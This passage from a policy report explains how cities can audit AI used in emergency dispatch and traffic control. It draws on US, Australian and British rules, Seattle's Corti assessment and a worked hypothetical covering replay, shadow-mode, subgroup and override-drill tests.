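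The American rules fit a city brain best. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum usually called M-25-21, sets them out. It presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions in safety-critical parts of traffic control and emergency services. It presumes the same of police AI that forecasts crime or detects weapons, including gun detectors, which the EU's high-risk list does not name. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, and give it a fail-safe where practicable. A named official must sign to accept the remaining risk. If the agency cannot meet the requirements, it must stop using the AI.

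The phrase "principal basis" is the weak point in the memorandum's definition of high-impact AI. Having a person oversee the decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-impact category, but a fire department that borrowed this definition could still argue that a prompt is only one of many things a dispatcher considers. A city could close this gap by covering any AI whose output a dispatcher sees before deciding. The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, and its definition of an agency excludes even the government of Washington, DC.

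Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed on a national assurance framework in 2024, and a separate policy sets mandatory requirements for federal agencies. The change log in APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*, which a language model helps to write, gives an example of the practical effect. By March 2026 the commission had an impact assessment process and an internal register with a named owner for each use of AI, and it had to report high-risk uses to the government's Digital Transformation Agency.

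Two voluntary sets of documents are also relevant to cities. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has an AI accountability framework that lists questions for auditors on governance, data, performance and monitoring. The GovAI Coalition, a network mostly of local governments, shares templates, including a fact sheet for suppliers to fill in. A city can make the fact sheet binding by attaching it to a contract.

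### What Seattle's assessment asked and what it left out

On 31 August 2026 the Seattle Fire Department completed a 17-page privacy and AI impact assessment of a product from Corti. The assessment covers a pilot of a note-taking app for ambulance crews, not the live triage prompts on 911 calls. Even so, it is a good example of what a department can reveal when it fills in an assessment form.

The form covers what the technology does, whose data it uses, how patients learn about it, who can see the data and when the department deletes them. The answers are mostly clear. The app transcribes the conversation between crew and patient. A crew member corrects the transcript, a language model picks out details such as blood pressure and medicines, and the crew member checks these before pasting them into the medical record. Patients can refuse. The pilot should last at least six months.

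The department gave much weaker answers to questions about performance. Asked on the form for metrics, it replies that it and Corti will "partner on any analysis", but it gives no metric and no result that would end the pilot. It lists error rates among the main concerns about generative AI but does not report an error rate. As evidence of benefit, it says that hospitals and doctors' offices have used the software for years, but a moving ambulance is noisier than a doctor's office. It also does not plan to compare errors between patients with different accents, although a city technology officer raised this as a risk of Corti's AI in 2019.

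The main safeguard is that people check the output more than once. These checks are less independent than they look, because the same crew member may make all of them, and someone who overlooked a wrong dose in the transcript could easily overlook it again in the summary. As a cheap outside check, the department could have a paramedic who was not on the call compare 300 randomly chosen notes with what was said. If none contained a serious error, the true rate of such errors would probably be below 1%.

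That check requires the original material, and the assessment is unclear about whether any will be kept. It says the department will keep no records after transferring the notes, but the next sentence says it will store the original transcript according to city rules. Corti keeps the log of actions on its own systems. The assessment is also dated August 31, although the pilot was due to begin that month. Canada's rules would have required publication before launch.

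### What reviews have found about compliance

The simplest failure of a public AI inventory is to omit AI that the agency uses. GAO found that the US Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, although it was supposed to publish one every year. The news site FedScoop reported that the agency had used AI since at least 2021, when it introduced a tool to combat fraud in pandemic loans, and that it had an internal list of 21 uses from 2024. Officials told GAO that by March 2025 each of the 21 had been retired or paused, or had never been put into use. The agency's first public inventory appeared in March 2026 and listed seven uses, according to MeriTalk.

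Inventories can also include projects that do not involve AI, as GAO found in 2023 when it told 15 federal agencies to correct theirs (Biometric Update).

Britain has done better, though slowly. An official told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records, so the team responsible for the standard had to work through departments in stages. The Government Digital Service counted just over 70 records in May 2025, and there were 125 in the spring of 2026. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that departments met their target of publishing a record for every tool they had identified by March 2025. The target excluded unidentified tools and those of the departments' associated public bodies.

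US agencies had until April 2026 to apply M-25-21's safeguards to high-impact AI or switch it off. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported what it found in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 systems and taken four others out of use. NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact system. The departments of Justice, Transportation and Homeland Security were among those that had published no update.

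Some agencies complied by reclassifying their systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft Copilot tools. These decisions may well be right, because an office assistant that drafts letters is unlikely to endanger anyone. But the safeguards then no longer apply, and the agency that makes the decision is the one that benefits. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports official guidance that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category. A city could use similar reasoning to exempt AI that "supports" a dispatcher.

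By comparison, FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use. This is limited reassurance, since a waiver lifts particular requirements while reclassification lifts all of them. An auditor should look at the downgraded systems before the waivers. Waivers could still become more important. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans on certain uses.

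An agency can complete its AI inventory and still give the public very little information. GAO found that Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory contained the required information but gave little detail about how well its immigration enforcement tools performed, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) are harsher in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, arguing that the department failed to meet even the current minimal standards. At the IRS, an inspector general found inconsistent tracking of data-quality checks on high-impact models (Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

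Nearly all of this evidence concerns national governments, which have more staff and clearer duties than cities. Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, argues that American local governments often rely on informal and inconsistent accountability, and that dependence on private suppliers makes independent audits harder. City registers are probably no more complete than federal ones, though nobody seems to have measured how complete they are.

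### Scope, inventory and access to logs

A hypothetical example illustrates the rest of an audit. A city receives 50,000 emergency medical calls a year. Its AI rates each call as urgent or non-urgent, and a dispatcher decides what to send. Hospital records show that 1,000 of the callers were critically ill.

The auditor first writes down a question and a pass mark. The question might be what percentage of critically ill callers the AI rates as non-urgent, and the pass mark might be at most 5%. The auditor has to set both before anyone sees the results, or the city can choose whichever measure looks best. A department may try to narrow the question to whether the software was running, which is a much easier test to pass.

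The auditor next builds an **inventory** of everything that influences a call, including features added by software updates. To do this, the auditor compares the city's AI register with supplier invoices, software licences and the connections between the dispatch system and other modules, and asks dispatchers what appears on their screens. When GAO reviewed the tax service's AI, it checked the internal and public inventories against law, policy and leading practices. A department can hide a tool by listing it as "call analytics", splitting it into several harmless parts or calling it a pilot for years. M-25-21 exempts pilots only if they are limited in scale and duration, and a city should also set an end date.

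The contract determines how much the auditor can see. Each log entry should contain the call's reference number, the AI's rating, the software version, and what the dispatcher did. If the contract gives the city no right to this data, the supplier can refuse to provide it or charge for it. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) recommends that cities include clauses on audit access, updates and end dates in their contracts. The city also needs to decide how long to keep the logs. For US federal agencies, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains when inputs, outputs and audit trails count as official records.

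A supplier could hand over only the log entries that suit it. The auditor can catch this by comparing the log with the telephone exchange's own count. If the exchange recorded 4,200 medical calls in a month and the AI's log contains 4,050, someone has to account for the other 150. They may have arrived while the AI was down, which the auditor would also want to know.

### Replaying old calls and running in shadow mode

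In a **replay**, the auditor runs last year's recordings through the AI and compares its ratings with the hospital records. Suppose the AI rates 870 of the 1,000 critically ill callers as urgent and misses 130. Its sensitivity is 87%, and its miss rate of 13% is well above the 5% pass mark. If the AI was already in use at the time and gave the same ratings, the auditor can then check the logs to see how many of the 130 a dispatcher upgraded.

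A supplier can improve the score without improving the service in at least three ways. First, if it has trained the model on the test calls, the model may do better on them than on new ones, so the auditor should use calls from after the last training date. Second, the supplier could submit a better version than the one in the control room. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, would reveal the swap. Third, the supplier could lower the threshold for rating a call as urgent. An AI that rates every call as urgent misses no urgent calls, so the auditor has to report false alarms as well.

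If the supplier will not give access to the model itself, M-25-21 lets an agency query the service and observe the output, or give the supplier test data and get the results back. The first option is safer because the agency, not the supplier, runs the test.

A replay cannot show how the AI would handle today's calls, so a new version should also run in **shadow mode** for several weeks. This can reveal practical faults, such as the overloaded servers in Copenhagen's trial. With about 19 critically ill callers a week, the city needs nearly 16 weeks to reach 300, enough to estimate a 13% miss rate to within about four percentage points.

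A supplier can make a shadow-mode trial look better by lending extra servers or asking for another month whenever results are poor. Fixing the trial's length and equipment in advance prevents both. Shadow mode cannot measure how dispatchers will react, because they never see the ratings.

### Errors by district and group

An average can hide a group that the AI serves badly, so the auditor splits the same 1,000 patients by whether the call needed an interpreter.

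| Callers | Critically ill | Rated non-urgent | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With an interpreter** | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| **Without an interpreter** | 920 | 106 | 12% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

With only 80 patients, the 30% could be off by about ten points either way, but it would still be well above 12%. The table does not explain the difference. The AI may struggle with the caller's speech, or it may give its rating before the interpreter has joined. Listening to the 24 calls would probably show which is happening, and the second problem is much easier to fix.

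Small groups need more caution. If the AI misses three of ten patients in one district, the true miss rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The auditor should report that there are too few cases to judge and combine several years of data, because leaving the district out could suggest that there is no problem there.

District figures are easy to manipulate by moving the boundaries. Suppose the AI misses 15 of 50 patients in a poor harbour district and 25 of 250 in its richer neighbour. The rates are 30% and 10%, but merging the districts gives a rate of about 13%, close to the city average. Changing the denominator can make the misses look even rarer. The 130 missed patients are only 0.26% of all 50,000 calls, and a press office could truthfully publish that figure. The auditor should choose the groups and denominators at the start, together with people who know which residents have had trouble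 getting help.

### An override drill and a fallback test

The earlier steps test the AI's ratings. The auditor also has to find out whether the control room can stop it.

In an **unannounced override drill**, the auditor arrives at a randomly chosen time, tells the shift supervisor that the AI has started giving wrong ratings, and asks for it to be switched off. The auditor times how long it takes for the ratings to disappear from every screen, and checks whether anyone is still acting on an old rating, as police did at Kenwood High School. One senior person outside the control room knows about the drill and can call it off if a real emergency needs everyone's attention.

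The drill records how long staff take and what obstacles they meet. If the day shift takes two minutes and the night shift takes forty, perhaps only the day manager has the password. The easiest way to cheat is to warn staff beforehand, even if only with a message telling them to have the manual ready that week. A city can also drill only its best shift or keep a supplier's engineer on the phone. Running drills at several randomly chosen times, including a weekend night, makes these tricks less useful.

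The **fallback test** continues from the end of the drill. Dispatchers keep working without the AI for a whole shift, first at a quiet time and later at a busy one. For traffic signals, the city would cut the AI's connection to a group of junctions and time how long each takes to switch to its fixed timetable. The evidence is how long the queues of callers or cars are compared with a similar shift when the AI was on.

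Staff cuts can break a fallback that worked when the city bought the system. Suppose the centre gets 60 calls an hour at its busiest, and each call takes a dispatcher five minutes with the AI and six without it. The centre then needs at least five dispatchers with the AI and six without. If the city has cut the shift to five, they can handle only 50 calls an hour without the AI, and the queue grows by ten callers every hour. Similar staffing problems are already affecting oversight elsewhere. An IT official at the US agriculture department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). A city can hide the shortage by calling in extra dispatchers for the test, so the auditor should compare that day's roster with an ordinary week's.

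### Complaints, publication and follow-up

Complaints can reveal harm that the auditor did not think to measure. Few complaints will mention AI, because most callers don't know it was involved, so the auditor should search for delays and then look up each call in the log. The auditor should also check for repeat calls, since a person who calls three times in an hour is complaining even if they never file a form. Pamela Hogan called 911 back several times during her ten-hour wait in Seattle. A department can hide this evidence by closing complaints as "resolved" once someone has replied, so the auditor should read a sample of closed ones.

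The city should then publish the audit, including the software version, the methods, the numbers behind each percentage and the tests the system failed. The usual reasons for withholding information are security and commercial secrecy. Under the British policy, departments can withhold information for either reason, but they should avoid applying the commercial exemption too broadly and should tell suppliers before they bid what must be disclosed. A city can weaken a critical audit by publishing only a summary, which Canada's rules allow for peer reviews. It would be better to publish the full text, removing only the passages that would help an attacker and marking each gap with a reason.

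For the **follow-up**, each finding needs an owner, a deadline and a repeat of the test that the system failed. Departments often have an incentive to count a new policy as a repair. If the AI missed 30% of critically ill callers who used an interpreter, the finding should stay open until a test on new calls shows a clearly lower miss rate, even if every dispatcher has attended a course. Departments can also avoid scrutiny by narrowing what the auditor may examine, as Seattle's technology department did when it ruled that the fire department's technologies were not surveillance.

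A city should also repeat part of the audit after a major update. M-25-21 defines a significant modification as one that changes the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documents become misleading. A new speech-recognition model would qualify in the invented city, and replaying the 1,000 calls would be a quick first check.

### Who should do the audit

An internal auditor knows the system and can usually get the logs without a dispute. M-25-21 uses internal review for impact assessments, with a reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the AI. This is cheap and can catch honest mistakes, but it is less likely to stop a project that the agency's head has already announced, because the reviewer and the project team both work for that person.

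If the supplier pays for an outside assessor, the city saves money and may get more technical skill, but the assessor has a conflict of interest because failing too many clients may drive them away. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) describes this problem in cloud computing, where the US government relies on "independent" assessors paid by the companies whose security claims they verify. Such reports can still be useful, since a buyer can repeat a well-documented test, but a city should not accept a certificate without the data behind it.

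An auditor who answers to the city council or a national parliament has less reason to please the supplier or the department, but may still be unable to get the evidence. GAO spent 18 months examining the data practices of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Four agencies gave it incomplete information and two did not engage with it, so it could not be sure that the public's data had been protected (Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*). A city auditor with no contractual right to the supplier's logs would be in an even weaker position, because the evidence may be on a company's servers in another country.

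For dispatch and public-order alerts, where a mistake can cause a death or a wrongful arrest, the city auditor's office seems the best choice to run the audit, with outside specialists for the replay and the statistics. The supplier can still pay for the audit through a contract fee, as long as the money goes to the auditor's office and the supplier has no say in whom the office hires. Routine signal timing needs less scrutiny, so internal engineers could run most of the tests, and the auditor could repeat a random few to see whether the results match.
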